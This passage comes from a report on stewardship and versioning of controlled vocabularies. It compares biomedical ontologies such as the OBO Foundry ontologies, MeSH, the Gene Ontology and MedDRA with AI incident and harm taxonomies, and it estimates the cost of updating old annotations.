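One year was a short trial for a project that depends on volunteers, and there were some signs of progress. Fewer pairs of ontologies overlapped heavily, meaning that at least 30 per cent of one ontology's terms matched terms in the other. The six full members overlapped very little, apart from the frog and zebrafish ontologies. But the six mostly covered unrelated subjects, so their developers had not needed to give up their own terms.

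Musen also worked on a much larger study, *A Systematic Analysis of Term Reuse and Term Overlap across Biomedical Ontologies* (Kamdar, Tudorache and Musen, 2016). It covered 377 ontologies, with 5.7 million terms, from BioPortal, a public library of biomedical ontologies, as it stood in January 2015. The researchers matched synonyms as well as main names, so they could link "cardiac muscle" to "myocardium".

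Their main result was an overlap of 25 to 31 per cent, with reuse below 9 per cent. But they counted reused terms as overlap, which the 2011 study did not. Without those terms, the overlap is 18 to 22 per cent. The reuse figure is also on the high side, because its upper end comes from links that a separate project, the Unified Medical Language System, added after developers had written the terms. Only 6.6 per cent of terms were reused copies with the same identifier.

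Many developers had tried to reuse terms and failed. The correct identifier for one term in the Foundational Model of Anatomy ends in "FMA_31396", but some ontologies put extra text in the middle of the identifier, so software treated their copies as different terms. Kamdar and colleagues found 101 versions of BFO identifiers, although BFO then had only 39 terms. When they also excluded failed attempts like these, the overlap fell to between 13 and 17 per cent. About a quarter of the unlinked overlap therefore came from developers who accepted the rule but got the identifier wrong, an error that software could help to correct.

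Matching synonyms also creates errors. The software ignored word order, so it treated the second bone of the third finger and the third bone of the second finger as the same thing. It also discarded common words such as "was", so it confused "WAS gene", a particular gene, with "gene". Kamdar and colleagues advise readers to treat their estimates as an upper bound.

The later study used broader matching, and only 113 of its 377 ontologies were Foundry members or candidates, so the rise from about 3 per cent to at least 13 per cent does not mean that the Foundry's ontologies had become less orthogonal. The developers of most of the others had never agreed to the rule. The overlap still affects users who combine ontologies from a large library. One ontology had imported "hepatic oval stem cell" from both the Cell Ontology and the Foundational Model of Anatomy, with no link between the two terms.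 Two annotators could label the same kind of cell with different identifiers, and a search for one identifier would miss the data labelled with the other.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2011 count for the Foundry's ontologies alone. Later studies mostly examine the quality of reuse. In *An empirical analysis of ontology reuse in BioPortal*, Ochs, Perl and colleagues (2017) identified 197 ontologies that reused content, but only 108 of them used borrowed terms to help define their own. *Ontology Reuse* (2022) counted 720,844 technical issues across 30 OBO ontologies, only two of which had none. The problems were less widespread than that total suggests, because more than 40 per cent of the issues came from one kind of cross-reference in ChEBI. Redondo-Aniorte, Abad-Navarro and Fernández-Breis (2024) warn in *Analysis of the Impact of Orthogonality* that poorly implemented reuse can lose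 information and make an ontology harder for people and software to read.

### How the Foundry reviews new ontologies

The Foundry now looks for overlap before it accepts an ontology. The developers declare a subject, and the Foundry's software lists any existing ontologies that share it. The list is only a rough guide, because two ontologies on the same broad subject may have no terms in common. *OBO Foundry in 2021* says that a person still has to check the scope.

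The OBO Foundry's *Commitment To Collaboration (principle 10)* requires developers to show that they have looked for related ontologies and tried to talk to the people who run them. An email thread on the Foundry's discussion list can be enough. Coordinating two ontologies from the same group doesn't count. If two ontologies compete, their developers should divide the subject or consider merging the ontologies, and the Foundry can mediate. For example, the developers of the Cell Line Ontology, the Cell Ontology and OBI resolved the overlap between their ontologies and published a joint paper about it.

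In 2025, for example, reviewers assessed the Exercise Medicine Ontology, which is meant to help doctors prescribe exercise. Its developers had included terms that belonged to other subjects. The reviewers told them to import these terms from existing ontologies, including the Human Disease Ontology, according to the OBO Foundry's eighth newsletter. They also asked the developers to document any requests for new terms that they sent to other ontologies. The application stayed open while the developers made the changes.

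Reviewers can catch duplicate terms when an ontology applies to join the Foundry, but members can still add duplicates later. The Foundry also has limited power over its members. In 2021, it did not require an ontology to meet every principle to stay on its list.

Most biomedical ontologies are outside the Foundry's control. *Coordinating virus research* (2024) reports that the Foundry's library has just over 250 ontologies. BioPortal, which includes them, had 1,549 by 2025 (*BioPortal*).

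### Slow replies and missing maintainers

Smith expected scientists to maintain the ontologies in their fields because they would need them for their own research. In practice, many developers are academics on temporary grants for other projects, and they build an ontology only because the project needs one. They have to put the project's needs ahead of outside requests, and the money may run out while other people still depend on the ontology. Few ontologies are as secure as MedDRA, which has a single funded steward.

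Requests can therefore wait a long time. Uberon, an ontology of animal anatomy, and the Cell Ontology have each had backlogs of 200 to 300 open requests and error reports. Software closes any that stay inactive for 18 months, so the backlog may understate how many never received a proper answer.

A researcher with data to label this month may decide to create a local term instead. Principle 5 does not really permit this, because its exception applies when no suitable ontology exists, not when the maintainers of a suitable one are slow. But a researcher who follows the rule may have to delay a project or use a term that is too broad. If the researcher creates a local term and the maintainers later add the missing one, the same thing will have two identifiers, and someone will have to link them or relabel the data.

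Companies face a similar choice when they find a mistake in a public ontology. Correcting their own copy is quick, but they have to reapply the correction after every update and check that it doesn't conflict with the new release. Other users are also left with the mistake.

Some ontologies have no known contact person to ask. In 2018 the Foundry's volunteers emailed the contact person for every ontology on its list, and searched Google and PubMed, an index of medical papers, when they got no reply. Of 201 ontologies, 145 were under active development and 45 were obsolete. Five were still in use although nobody was developing them, and six were "orphaned", meaning that the volunteers could not identify a contact person.

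Six orphaned ontologies is a small number, but orthogonality makes each case more serious. Other ontologies are not supposed to define the same terms, so an orphan's users have no approved alternative, and nobody has clear authority to correct a definition or retire a term. An obsolete ontology causes less confusion because users know to look elsewhere.

Every active ontology passed the automated check for principle 11 in 2021, but that check confirms only that the Foundry has a contact person's name and email address on file. The check for a separate principle on responsiveness looks only for a link to a page where users can post requests, so an ontology could pass both checks without answering any requests.

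The Foundry has made it easier to notice when a maintainer has left. It lists each ontology as active, inactive or orphaned, so users can check before they rely on it. It also keeps contact details in a public file that maintainers can correct without publishing a new release. By May 2021, 113 people had contributed to these records. In its ninth newsletter, the OBO Foundry (2025) announced that when developers record where they discussed a term, they must give a web link instead of free text, so that users can go straight to the discussion.

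Other remedies reduce the work each request creates. BioPortal has a simple form that converts a user's suggestion into a pull request, a ready-made edit that takes effect if the maintainers approve it. Many ontologies also use the same editing software and procedures, so a volunteer who has learned to edit one can help with others. But maintainers still need time and expert knowledge to judge whether a proposed term is correct. Drug companies could supply some of both by having their own specialists correct the public ontologies, and at least one has started to.

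## Who should decide what the terms for AI harms mean?

Each term for an AI harm needs one steward who can correct or retire it, but different terms can have different stewards. Most AI taxonomies have an organisation or group behind them, but few make clear which person would deal with a faulty definition.

The second edition of the CSET taxonomy contains a definition that contradicts itself. One field records whether developers or researchers were testing a system in operational conditions, which are close to real use. According to the AI Incident Database (AIID) page of CSET definitions, annotators should answer "yes" if the test took place in controlled conditions, but also "no" if it did. Whoever wrote the definition probably copied a sentence from the field above. The error is easy to fix, but contributors are responsible for their own taxonomies, so the AIID's editors would have to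 ask CSET to fix it.

### Who maintains each taxonomy

| Taxonomy | Who can change a term | Named person | How outsiders can ask for a change | Who supports the work | Still active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | CSET | One for the first edition; none found for the second | Contact the team | Georgetown University hosts CSET | Annotation ended in June 2024 |
| GMF | Its maintainer | Nikiforos Pittaras | The AIID's public issue tracker | No separate funding found | Unclear |
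| MIT | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Project leaders, but no taxonomy editor | Contact the team | MIT FutureTech hosts the project | Yes |
| AIAAIC | A volunteer working group | None found for the taxonomy | Take part in the group | Volunteers | Unclear since 2024 |
| OECD definition | The OECD | None found | Through governments and expert groups | Member governments | Yes |

In 2021 McGregor directed comments on the first edition of the CSET taxonomy to Helen Toner, through a general CSET address. Heather Frase, who helped design the second edition, now heads another organisation. CSET still offers to answer questions about the taxonomy but does not promise to revise it. The public annotation guide had no edits after July 2023 and no open requests when the software index Ecosyste.ms last checked it, in May 2024.

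GMF depends on one person, Pittaras, whose departure could easily leave it without a maintainer. Outsiders can at least raise problems in public. For example, Paeth and colleagues link to a discussion on the AIID's issue tracker about incidents without a technical failure, such as deliberate deepfakes, which GMF was not designed to explain.

MIT has the largest team. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page lists a project director, Alexander Saeri, and several senior researchers, though none has the title of taxonomy editor. It is less clear who maintains the AI Incident Database's copy of MIT's terms. The database's *About* page names CSET and Pittaras as taxonomy editors and leaves out MIT. Its French page for the MIT taxonomy names Pittaras and McGregor as the people responsible, apparently because somebody reused the GMF page. A reader of the French page who noticed that the copy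 lacks subdomain 7.6 could easily write to the wrong people.

The AIAAIC group made its decisions by "rough consensus", a procedure from internet engineering that lets a group go ahead once it has properly considered the objections, even if some members still disagree. Abercrombie and colleagues report that the taxonomy took hundreds of hours of work, and they doubt that volunteers can sustain that effort.

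The people who make these taxonomies often work together. Frase sits on the AIID's board and belongs to the OECD's network of AI experts. McGregor advises the MIT initiative. Two members of the AIAAIC group, Delaram Golpayegani and Harshvardhan Pandit, also helped build AIRO and VAIR, a separate set of AI risk terms. The taxonomies conflict even though their makers knew of one another, and these people should be able to agree fairly easily on who is responsible for which terms.

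Paying for the work may be harder. McGregor (2026) reports in *Funding the AIID* that the database's hosting costs jumped. In November 2025 alone, it sent out enough data for nearly 80,000 copies of the complete database. He considers philanthropic grants badly suited to maintenance, and is looking for sponsors among companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services, offering them "direct input into the development of the database" in return.

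Sponsors' input might only involve asking for a new search feature. But if it extended to the categories, a sponsor could press for terms that suit its customers, so the AIID should state what sponsors can influence. The AIAAIC group avoided this risk by taking no money from companies or governments, which is why it depends on volunteers.

### The AIID's policy on new taxonomies

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative (RAIC), doesn't control the taxonomies it hosts, but it can set conditions for accepting them. The *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (30 May 2025) lists seven principles for judging new proposals. A taxonomy should be machine-readable, have unique identifiers for its categories and not substantially duplicate an existing taxonomy. Its definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes between annotators. The AIID prefers contributors who will maintain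 their taxonomy and keep applying it to new incidents.

The three taxonomies that the AIID already lists would have trouble meeting this standard. CSET no longer applies its terms to new incidents, and GMF's terms have no identifiers. MIT's category "Malicious actors & misuse" is hard to reconcile with another principle, that categories should not blame the parties involved.

The policy requires identifiers to be unique but not permanent, so position numbers such as MIT's "7.3" would qualify. It also has no rules on version numbers, retired terms or relabelling old incidents. A contributor could satisfy all seven principles, then renumber the categories a month later and make thousands of existing labels misleading.

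The policy's example of maintenance is clarifying a taxonomy when ambiguities arise. Unlike the OBO Foundry's rules, the policy does not distinguish clarifying a definition from changing what the term covers.

The rule against duplication could also protect a taxonomy that nobody is using. Suppose the AIAAIC group offered its 69 harms to the AIID. These harms overlap with CSET's categories, so the AIID could reject them as duplicates, even though CSET stopped annotating in 2024. But the preference for active contributors would favour the AIAAIC group. The policy doesn't rank its principles, so the people making the decision would have to choose which principle to follow.

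It is unclear whether the AI Incident Database (AIID) applies this policy. The policy appears on a test version of the website, and the footer of the public site had no link to it in late 2026. The AIID's public list of taxonomies has a much shorter rule, which requires only "sufficient quality and completeness" and leaves responsibility with the contributors.

### One steward per term, several taxonomies

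A single steward can correct mistakes such as the one in CSET's definition of operational testing, and also helps when one group borrows another's terms. Mylius based the ten harm categories in his severity scale on CSET's taxonomy, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative later added three more. One of Mylius's ten is privacy infringement, which has no category in the second edition of CSET's taxonomy. Someone who disagreed with a privacy rating might reasonably complain to CSET, even though CSET did not write that category.

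CSET designed its framework for others to customise, so it was reasonable for Mylius to adapt the terms. CSET also documented its own changes in one place so that users could compare the resulting taxonomies. If MIT gave its 13 categories their own identifiers, people could distinguish them from CSET's, and if it named a steward for them, people would know where to send complaints.

The argument for plurality is that reasonable people classify incidents differently. McGregor pointed out in 2021 that the AI Incident Database (AIID) collects several news reports about the same incident because no single account is definitive. Its reports then came from 1,199 authors at 547 publications. CSET likewise warns on its AIID charts that other organisations, using other definitions, may disagree about whether an incident was an AI harm.

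Allowing more than one list of harms is also practical. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), McGregor (2026) counted about 23 organisations involved in incident reporting, 19 industry groups that share security information, and dozens of others. He argued for many databases with different purposes, all sharing their data. Getting so many organisations to agree on one list would take years, and the result would probably satisfy neither a child-safety charity nor a car regulator.

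These two arguments are compatible because people can disagree about an incident without two groups controlling the same term. They may accept a definition but apply it differently. For example, two annotators could read CSET's definition of public-sector deployment and give opposite answers about the arrest over the mistranslated Facebook post. A database can record both answers without a second definition. People who want a different definition can create their own term with its own identifier.

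Having several taxonomies conflicts with orthogonality, the stricter biomedical rule against defining the same thing in two places. CSET's "detrimental content" and MIT's "Misinformation" domain could each have a steward and still overlap. Biomedicine has only partly achieved orthogonality after two decades, so AI taxonomies shouldn't have to meet that rule at the start, when naming a steward for each existing term is much easier.

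Databases can also identify the same incident without putting it in the same category. Paeth and colleagues cite the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which inspired the AIID and gives each software flaw a standard number that researchers, companies and governments all use. Two AI databases could likewise use the same number for an incident that one labels "fraud" and the other "psychological harm".

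### Terms that depend on values and law

The biomedical model was designed for terms such as "phosphoprotein". The OBO Foundry's rule on stable meanings depends on whether an edit would change the things that a term denotes. A chemist can test whether a protein has a phosphate group, but no laboratory test can show whether an automated decision violated democratic norms. Paeth and colleagues write that even the definition of an AI incident involves questions of values and law. CSET's guidance reduced disagreement among its annotators but could not eliminate it, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differed.

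A new law can change what some terms mean, even if nobody edits their definitions. CSET has a category for treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as religion or age. According to its definition, US federal law protects people from age discrimination only if they are over 40, so CSET records harm to minors in a separate field. If Congress lowered the threshold to 30, annotators who followed the definition would start to include people in their thirties, and the count could rise without any increase in discrimination.

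The term's meaning would change while its wording stayed the same, as with Cimino's "not elsewhere classified" terms. The steward could prevent this by naming the law and its date in the definition. When the law changed, the steward would create a new term, and the count for the old term would end instead of rising.

Company rules can have a similar effect. McGregor argued in his NIST talk that misuse of an AI model is a security incident if the model was not supposed to fulfil the request. Under this definition, if two companies' chatbots help criminals write the same scam email but only one company forbids this, only that company has a security incident. It could reduce its incident count by dropping the rule, even though the victims would be no better off.

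Disputes are harder when people disagree about whether something belongs in a classification at all. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until the association's trustees voted to remove it in 1973. Opponents forced a referendum in 1974, and the members upheld the decision by 5,854 votes to 3,810. Both sides cited research, but whether homosexuality was an illness depended largely on what psychiatrists thought a disorder was.

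The association kept the code 302.0 for a new diagnosis, "sexual orientation disturbance", which covered only people who were distressed by their orientation or wanted to change it. Anyone who counted that code in records from before and after the change would therefore add up two different diagnoses. The association renamed and redefined the diagnosis again in 1980 and dropped it in 1987.

Biomedical versioning would have prevented the confusion over the code, even though the psychiatrists disagreed about values. They could have retired code 302.0, kept its original definition, and given the new diagnosis a new code. An old record would then show that a doctor in 1970 had applied the definition of the time, without implying that the patient was ill. Cimino's version of the rule suits such cases better than the Foundry's because it preserves what people meant by a term, whether or not they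 were right.

The objection is therefore a strong argument against leaving every definition to experts, but a weak one against fixing meanings at all. Only the association's members could vote in 1974, and most of the people they were classifying had no say. Stewards of terms such as "discrimination" or "loss of autonomy" need some way to hear from the people who suffer those harms. The AIAAIC group recruited volunteers of different nationalities and professions through an open call, which is a start, but people with time to attend a meeting every two weeks are not typical of those harmed.

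Abercrombie and colleagues make the related objection that a taxonomy of harms from new technology has to be flexible, whereas stability suits the naming of plants and animals. But the biomedical rule fixes only the meanings of existing terms, so editors can still add terms for new harms.

### How AIRO and VAIR followed the EU AI Act

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin had to define AI terms while legislators were still changing them. They built the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) and its companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), to help companies document their systems under the EU AI Act. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* describes how they worked through seven versions of the Act, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the final text in July 2024.

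The researchers began with one ontology, then split it in two as it became harder to manage. AIRO has 56 classes for general concepts such as "risk" and "purpose", and VAIR has 402 for particular kinds of these, including 118 purposes and 44 sources of risk. The general concepts changed little from one draft to the next, apart from definitions taken directly from the Act, so most of the new terms went into VAIR. When the final Act dropped some uses of AI from its high-risk list, the researchers kept the corresponding terms to make VAIR more comprehensive. As a result, older descriptions that use those terms still make sense.

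To choose between authorities, the researchers used the Act's definition of a term when there was one, and otherwise turned to standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They recorded the source of each borrowed definition so users can tell who wrote it.

The researchers wrote their own definition of "risk" because neither authority had a suitable one. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. ISO's risk vocabulary defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether that effect is good or bad. The researchers' definition limits risk to potential harm and links it to causes and consequences. They also added a separate concept, "impact", for effects on people and society, because ISO focuses on the organisation managing the risk. For example, if exam-monitoring software is less accurate for students with darker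 skin, the university may get unreliable results, but a student may be falsely accused of cheating.

Their version control was weaker. They recorded every change in the project's GitHub history but did not publish a numbered release for each draft of the Act, because they wanted the first stable release to match the final law. But they had already published papers about early versions, so other researchers could have started using terms that were still changing. The July 2026 amendments then changed the law again.

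Research grants paid for AIRO and VAIR, so the terms needed someone to maintain them after the project ended. The researchers approached the group that maintains the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a set of machine-readable terms designed mainly around the EU's data protection law. AIRO already used some of the vocabulary's terms, such as "data" and "legal basis". The group makes decisions by consensus and belongs to the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards.

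The group first had to agree to cover AI as well as privacy. It reorganised the vocabulary into modules, then considered the proposed concepts and their relevance to the rest of the vocabulary. It created one module for AI and another for the AI Act, and expanded its existing modules for technology and risk. This was the first time it had incorporated a major outside resource.

The terms now have a maintainer, but few people use the versions in the Data Privacy Vocabulary. The researchers examined studies that cited their earlier papers, up to July 2026. They found that 22 of the 63 studies citing AIRO reused it in some form, as did 8 of the 58 citing VAIR with that vocabulary. They found only two that used AIRO's terms through the Data Privacy Vocabulary. The original versions also remain available separately, so two versions of the same concept could drift apart unless somebody keeps them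 aligned.

This is a useful precedent for CSET or the AIAAIC group if either can no longer maintain its terms. But the Data Privacy Vocabulary could not simply replace their taxonomies with VAIR's terms, because VAIR has only five kinds of impact, while the AIAAIC taxonomy has 69 harms.

### The OECD, ISO and national bodies

Official bodies have more authority than research teams, but none is well suited to maintaining every term. Legislatures have to define the terms that create legal duties, such as "serious incident" in the EU AI Act. People who run a database can copy that definition, but if they change the wording, even to improve it, they can no longer claim to count what the law covers. The best they can do is record which version of the law they used. Legislatures can also adopt each other's terms, as New York did with California's "critical safety incident".

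The OECD is the strongest candidate to define "incident" and "hazard". Sidhu and colleagues note that it has kept its definition of an incident stable. AIID editors already plan to align their "issues" with its "hazards". The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) has an open licence, so others can reuse the text, and translators must identify any changes they make.

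The OECD is less suited to defining detailed harms. Its definition has only four broad groups of harm, and governments would probably take too long to agree on a new term each time someone found a new use for deepfakes. The public also has limited influence over the OECD's data. Agarwal and Nene noted in January 2025 that its incident monitor did not accept open submissions, unlike the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository.

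ISO handles versioning better than most of the AI taxonomies because it publishes numbered, dated standards. When it replaced its 2009 risk vocabulary with a new standard in 2022, AIRO's developers had to update their references but not the ontology's design. CSET's annotators already use ISO's two-letter country codes to record where an incident happened. But a risk vocabulary written for organisations pursuing their own objectives is a poor basis for deciding what counts as a violation of someone's rights.

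Official standards can also take a long time. The European standards bodies missed their deadline for the detailed standards for the AI Act, and by July 2026 they had still not published the full set.

At a May 2026 workshop on managing AI incidents held by NIST, a US agency, McGregor suggested that NIST could work on common data fields, standards for handling incidents and "naming things". NIST would be a sensible place to agree on the format of a date or the name of a field, but other countries would have less reason to accept American definitions of discrimination, such as those that use the age threshold of 40.

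Companies and governments also have an interest in how these terms are defined. McGregor told the workshop that companies need records of accidents to improve their products, but that product liability makes collecting them politically difficult. A company might therefore prefer a narrow definition of "accident". He saw governments as more willing to collect such records because they use a lot of AI themselves. But using AI also makes them responsible for some of the harm, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Independent databases should keep their own terms for harms caused by the state, even if they adopt official definitions for everything else.

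## What does it cost biomedicine to update old annotations, and what happens when nobody does?

When a steward changes or retires a term, someone has to update the records that already use it. Software can do this almost for free if the old term has an exact replacement. Otherwise, a person has to go back to the evidence, and biomedical databases pay from about $3 to more than $200 for a curator to work through one article. If nobody updates the records, a search for a new term misses the older ones, and the same experiment can seem to mean different things depending on which release a researcher uses.

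### What software can update

The US National Library of Medicine indexes biomedical articles with Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a vocabulary it revises every year. Its index, MEDLINE, covers decades of research, so each revision affects many old labels. The library's *Annual MEDLINE/PubMed Year-End Processing Activities (YEP)* explains how it handled revisions in the 2000s. The table combines its examples with one from the Gene Ontology.

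| Change to the vocabulary | Example | Can software update the old records? |
|---|---|---|
| New name, same meaning | "Pineal Body" became "Pineal Gland" (MeSH, 2003) | Yes |
| Replacement by a broader term | "Anabolic Steroids" gave way to "Anabolic Agents" (MeSH, 2004) | Yes, but the new label is less precise |
| Split | "Shrimp" gave way to four headings (MeSH, 2003) | Only in part |
| Retirement without an equivalent | "Methylated histone binding" (Gene Ontology) | No |
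| New term, nothing retired | "Abdominal Fat" (MeSH, 2006) | No |

When a heading is split, software can at least apply a temporary label. The library first replaced every "Shrimp" with "Decapoda (Crustacea)", which was correct but less specific, because that group also includes crabs and lobsters. It then looked for articles that belonged under one of three families of shrimp and gave them the narrower heading.

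In 2005 the library split "Seals" by replacing it everywhere with "Seals, Earless". That was wrong for articles about fur seals and sea lions, which have ears, so the library had to find those articles and correct them. If nobody has time to make such corrections, a temporary label that is too broad does less damage than one that is too narrow.

Software can also spread a mistake across a whole index. In 2004 the library replaced the heading "Blacks" with "African Americans" on every old record, because most of the articles concerned the United States. It then added a broader heading, "African Continental Ancestry Group", to records that also had a heading for another country. An article about Black patients in Brazil could therefore have ended up with both headings, even though "African Americans" was incorrect.

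### What needs a person

Cells attach chemical marks to histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, and these marks influence which genes are active. The Gene Ontology's editors retired terms such as "methylated histone binding" and "acetylated histone binding" because these terms recorded only that a protein attached to a marked histone, not what the protein did there.

The new terms describe three roles. A "writer" adds a mark, an "eraser" removes one, and a "reader" recognises a mark and links the histone to other molecules. A protein that binds a methylated histone might be a reader or an eraser, and software could not determine which from the old label. Curators reviewed more than 2,000 annotations by hand, Aleksander and colleagues report.

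Many of the new terms also require details that the old ones did not. For example, "histone H3K36me3 reader activity" applies only to proteins that recognise three methyl groups at one position on one type of histone. A curator has to look for that position in the original paper, whose authors may not have tested for it.

Even when an old term has an obvious equivalent, a curator may find a better replacement. The editors retired "DNA methylation on cytosine" because it duplicated a molecular function, the activity of the enzyme that attaches the methyl group. A program could have moved all the annotations to that function, but curators moved many of the genes to a term for the larger process, in which methylation helps pack DNA into a dense form that keeps genes switched off.

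The Gene Ontology Consortium saves some labour by deriving annotations from evolutionary models. *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* (Feuermann, Mi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Curators have built models for 6,333 families of related genes. In each model they mark where in the family's history a function appeared or disappeared, and software assigns the function to the genes that inherited it. The resulting set has 68,667 annotations and covers about 82 per cent of human protein-coding genes.

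After each release of the Gene Ontology, roughly once a month, software updates the models to deal with retired and merged terms and removes annotations that have lost their experimental support. It cannot add new terms, because a person has to judge whether the evidence fits them. When the editors created "histone chaperone activity", curators revised the original annotations and then added the term to the models for the relevant families.

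Correcting a model once updates every gene that inherits the function, so the work grows with the number of gene families rather than the number of genes. The models still need outside checking. Over seven years, the fission yeast and fruit fly databases sent the models' curators about 800 change requests.

### What a review costs

*How much does curation cost?* (Karp, 2016) gives the best-known estimate of curation costs, based on EcoCyc, a database about the bacterium *E. coli* that Karp works on. Over five years, EcoCyc spent $2.1 million on its curators and their management, excluding software, the website and quality checks. The curators added 9,606 publications, at $219 each. Two of them worked in Mexico and Australia, where overheads were lower, and Karp estimated that each publication would have cost about $320 if everyone had worked at an American university.

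EcoCyc's curators do unusually elaborate work, filling in up to 350 kinds of data field and writing short reviews of genes and pathways. Officials at the US National Institutes of Health had raised concerns about the cost of databases, and Karp responded that $219 was less than 0.1 per cent of the $250,000 he assumed it cost to produce a paper. That is a good argument for funding curation, but it doesn't help a database that has to cover the work from its own budget.

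Simpler annotations take much less time. In *A CTD–Pfizer collaboration*, Davis, Wiegers and colleagues (2013) describe how five curators reviewed 78,263 articles for links between drugs and diseases in about nine months. They averaged 5.5 minutes per article, including emails and meetings. Their usual work for the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, which also covers genes, took about 20 minutes per article. For the drug project they could often rely on the abstract, and they had only two codes for a drug's relationship to a disease, one for a possible cause or marker and one for a treatment.

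Hirschman, Fort and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing and curation*, put more typical times at 15 to 20 minutes per abstract. At $30 an hour, 5.5 to 20 minutes per abstract costs $2.75 to $10, not counting training and software. They also reported on experiments in which crowd workers did the job for about $1 to $3 per abstract. About 80 per cent of the matches these workers reported between genes and mutations were correct, compared with about 90 per cent for expert curators. For the approved uses of drugs, 96 per cent of the crowd workers' answers were correct.

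All of these figures are for first annotation, and re-annotation could cost more or less. It could cost less because the old record already cites the paper and the reviewer may have only one question to answer. But the reviewer may have to read the paper again to change one annotation, while the first curator could make several from one reading, about six on average in the Gene Ontology.

Direct figures for re-annotation are scarce. The closest come from *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues, 2026). BioCyc is a collection of databases, mostly about microbes, that starts with labels assigned by software. Curators then check some of the genomes against published experiments, which takes two weeks to three months of a person's time per genome.

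The three-month example is the database for *Lactiplantibacillus plantarum*, a bacterium used in industry. Curators made 1,661 changes to it: 960 to protein names, 558 to the reactions of enzymes and 143 to metabolic pathways. Three months is roughly 500 working hours, so each change took about 18 minutes. At $30 an hour, each would cost about $9, close to the top of Hirschman and colleagues' range.

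The work behind that average varied a lot. Some of the 960 new names changed only the style, and Caspi and colleagues estimate that about 608 changed what the database said a protein does. Dividing the total time by those alone gives nearly 50 minutes each, though the curators also spent time on proteins they left unchanged and on writing summaries. They were also correcting software's mistakes, not responding to a change in the vocabulary, so the 18 minutes is only a rough guide to the time that splitting a term would take.

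### A formula for the cost

Three numbers give a first estimate of what a change to a vocabulary will cost:

Cost = *N* × *s* × *c*

Here *N* is the number of records the change affects, *s* is the share of them without an exact replacement, and *c* is the cost of reviewing one record.

For the histone terms, *N* was a little over 2,000 and *s* was effectively 1, because curators reviewed the annotations by hand. Aleksander and colleagues do not give a cost. The review would have cost about $20,000 at $10 per record, or about $438,000 at EcoCyc's $219. The lower figure is probably closer, because the curators already knew which papers to check and didn't have to write a review of each gene. If 80 per cent of the annotations had had exact replacements, *s* would have been 0.2 and the lower estimate would have been $4,000.

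*N* is easy to count when editors retire a term, because every affected record has the old label, but much harder to count when they add a term without retiring one. In October 2005, shortly before the library introduced "Abdominal Fat", a search for those words found 5,573 articles that already had MeSH headings. Any of them might have needed the new one. Checking them all for this one heading would have taken about 510 hours and cost roughly $15,000 at 5.5 minutes per article, or about $56,000 at 20 minutes per article.

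The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as writing instructions, training reviewers and testing the software that makes the exact replacements. If two people review each record independently, *c* doubles. *N* grows while a steward delays, so splitting a faulty term costs ten times as much at 2,000 records as at 200.

### Three policies for old records

When Gene Ontology editors plan to retire a term, curators review its annotations by hand and move them to another term whenever possible. If no other term fits, the annotation remains only in archived releases. This policy suits the ontology's users, who mostly want to know what a gene does according to current knowledge. It also takes a lot of work, and over the past five years the consortium has spent more of its resources on reviewing existing terms and their annotations.

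When the National Library of Medicine renames or replaces a MeSH heading, it updates old records to match, but it typically doesn't add new headings to them, according to its *Annual MeSH Processing for 2025* (2024). A search for a new heading therefore finds only articles indexed after the heading was introduced. To find earlier work on abdominal fat, for example, a searcher has to use the old heading, "Adipose Tissue".

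The library makes exceptions for a few labels that describe types of article. In 2025 it applied "Scoping Review", a label for papers that map the research on a subject, to articles going back to 2020. It extended "Network Meta-Analysis" back to 2017, and had made a similar exception for "Systematic Review" in 2019. Doctors and researchers often limit their searches to these types of review, so they could miss important evidence if articles lack the labels.

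Old records also keep labels that the library has stopped using. In 2025 it discontinued 11 publication types, including "Technical Report" and "Legal Case". Indexers no longer apply them to new articles, but they remain searchable on old ones. A chart of technical reports would now show them disappearing, even if researchers were writing as many as ever.

Automatic indexing doesn't remove the delay. According to the National Library of Medicine's *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (2026), the library's indexing software would keep assigning some 2025 terms for two to three months while staff retrained it on the new vocabulary. The library planned to update those records afterwards. Until then, articles indexed in the same week would have a mix of old and new terms.

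MedDRA, the vocabulary for side effects of drugs, has the most regular system for updating old records. A separate organisation maintains it under the direction of a committee of the ICH, an international body that sets technical standards for medicines. Companies pay subscription fees based on their annual turnover, which help fund two releases a year. Regulators, academics and healthcare providers use MedDRA for free.

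Companies that keep databases of side effects can recode their existing cases when a new version of the MedDRA dictionary appears. Oracle's *Recode a MedDRA or MedDRA J dictionary*, part of the manual for its drug-safety software, describes this as necessary to keep the data consistent over time. If a company didn't recode its old cases, the same reaction could have different codes depending on when a patient reported it, and a cluster of cases might look smaller than it was.

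Much of the recoding is automatic. Drug-safety software from Veeva applies changes in the hierarchy to existing cases as soon as a company switches to the new version. Staff have to recode cases by hand only if a term's status has changed, for example because it is no longer current. The *Clinical Coding module*, a manual for another program, describes a tool that sorts old codes by whether their terms still exist and are current, and records each change in an audit trail.

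This works because annotators choose the most specific term and software derives the broader categories from the hierarchy. If MedDRA's editors move a type of rash from one group to another, nobody has to edit the cases, but the totals for both groups will change, so a reader needs to know which MedDRA version produced them.

Precision for Medicine's *When to up version your MedDRA and WHODrug dictionaries* advises that companies need not recode earlier clinical trials or those whose data they have locked. It also warns that recoding can add significantly to a trial's budget, and says there is no benefit in upgrading the dictionaries twice a year. Precision for Medicine sells recoding services, so it has no obvious reason to understate how much recoding the rules require.

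Two trials of the same drug may therefore use different versions of MedDRA. *Medical Coding Dictionary Management & Maintenance* (2023), a guide for people who manage trial data, tells them to name the version in every study report and keep a copy of each version used. Someone combining the trials later can then recode both to the same version. The guide also says that anyone who modifies a commercial dictionary should stop using its commercial name.

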